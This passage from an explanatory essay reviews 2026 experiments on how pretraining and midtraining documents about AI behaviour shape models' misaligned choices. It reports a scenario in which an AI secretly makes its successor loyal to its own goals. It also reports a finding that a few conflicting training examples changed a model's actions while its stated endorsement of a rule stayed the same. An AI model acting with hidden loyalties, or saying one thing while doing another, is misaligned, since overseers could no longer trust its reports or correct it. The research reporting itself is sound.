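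Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, ran the first controlled test. They trained four models, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), on about 550 billion tokens, or fragments of text. One model received ordinary web text. Another received web text with most discussion of AI removed, along with negative portrayals of intelligent non-humans such as HAL 9000. The other two received the ordinary text plus about 1 per cent artificial documents, such as news articles and science fiction passages, which showed AI systems behaving badly for one model and well for the other.

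The researchers then gave the models 4,174 scenarios with two possible actions. For example, an AI designing its successor could make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to its own. The artificial documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the scenarios. The researchers wrote no documents for the other 1,503, to see whether any effect would carry over. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action.

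| Training text | Scenarios with matching documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Documents about well-behaved AI had a far larger effect than documents about badly behaved AI, which raised the rate of misaligned choices by only six percentage points, to 51 per cent, on one set of scenarios and did not raise it on the other. A model that guessed would make the misaligned choice half the time, so 51 per cent is not evidence of a settled preference for misbehaviour. The filtered model supports the hypothesis better, because removing text about AI reduced misaligned choices on both sets. But the filter removed neutral and technical discussion as well as hostile portrayals, so the result cannot show how much of the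 reduction came from removing stories about rebellion.

Developers train a model further after this stage to make it helpful and safe. Tice and colleagues gave all four models the same further training and told them to be helpful, honest and harmless. On the scenarios with matching documents, the model with good examples still did better than the ordinary model, choosing the misaligned action 9 per cent of the time compared with 34 per cent. The model that had read extra stories about badly behaved AI now also did better than the ordinary one, so the harm from those stories had not lasted. The researchers suggest that a model that has learned to represent bad behaviour may be easier to train out of it. When they added the bad documents only towards the end of the first stage, some of the harm did last.

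The good documents also worked when they came only in the last tenth, or even the last hundredth, of the first stage. They lowered average scores on tests of general ability by two to four points and did not prevent emergent misalignment.

Anthropic's researchers had more success with different documents. According to *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), they eliminated emergent misalignment by training a model on texts that broke the association between cheating on tests and being bad in general. This supports a broader version of the hypothesis, in which models learn from text what kind of character goes with a given action. The same source cites the researcher Evan Hubinger's warning that the problem could worsen when models begin to see themselves as superhuman AI, because most writing about superhuman AI is even darker.

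### Do the effects hold in larger models?

Tice's models were far smaller than commercial models, and they answered multiple-choice questions instead of carrying out tasks. The researchers trained each version only once and did not use reinforcement learning, which companies now rely on heavily. The effects could be stronger or weaker in larger models. Tice and colleagues cite evidence that the influence of early training grows with model size, but companies also give their large models far more training afterwards.

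Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested the general method on models with up to 110 billion parameters in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*. They first trained the models on documents about dispatchers who choose ships for trading voyages and either follow a fair-minded charter or maximise profit. They then trained the models on 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice. When the motives later conflicted, the largest model followed the charter 90 per cent of the time if it had read about charter-following dispatchers.

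That influence was fragile. When the researchers replaced just 164 of the examples with ones that favoured profit, the same model followed the charter only 13 per cent of the time. In conversation, it still endorsed the charter about as often as before, so interviewing the model would not have revealed the change. Reinforcement learning also reduced the effect of the documents from 34 percentage points to 8 in a medium-sized model.

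The documents helped somewhat with rules that the examples never demonstrated. In the largest model, compliance with two such rules rose from 19 to 53 per cent. Much of that gain disappeared when the researchers removed demonstrations of those rules from the documents too, so describing good behaviour was less effective than showing it.

This result makes it less likely that a few decades of robot stories could determine how a heavily trained model behaves. However, the experiment differed from Tice's because it involved a profit-seeking ship dispatcher rather than a hostile AI, and Baines and colleagues say that companies may use better methods. The result also complicates the objection about size. All three main models, which had at least 12 billion parameters, were sensitive to a few conflicting examples, while a model with 4 billion did not respond to the documents at all. Tests on a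 small model can therefore miss an effect that larger models show.

### From experiments to history

The claim that the tool-or-adversary dichotomy hid other possibilities is about writers, engineers and officials over many decades. The experiments on people mostly involved members of the public who read a few sentences and answered at once. They show that a description can lead readers to hold an AI's developer more responsible and its user less, which makes the historical claim more plausible. The effects were small, which counts against any version of the claim in which a single word or film changed what a society believed. The experiments provide little evidence about engineers who heard the same description throughout their careers, or about institutions that built their budgets around it.

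The experiments also measured whom people blamed and what they feared, whereas the historical claim is about what people failed to consider. Researchers could test that claim more directly with the retailer's overspend. They could describe the purchasing system to some people as a tool, to others as a possible opponent, and to the rest in neutral terms. They could then ask everyone to list explanations for the overspend. If the dichotomy keeps people from considering some explanations, the first two groups should list a badly designed score, or competitors that all order early, less often than the third group does.

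The experiments on models cannot explain decisions that people made before language models existed, but they raise the possibility that old stories now affect models as well as their human audience. To show that such stories had made a particular commercial model worse, its developer would have to retrain it without them, which would be extremely expensive. To show that the stories had influenced people's decisions, historians would need records of those decisions, such as minutes showing that a funding committee rejected work on slow or shared harms because nobody could name a faulty machine or an enemy.
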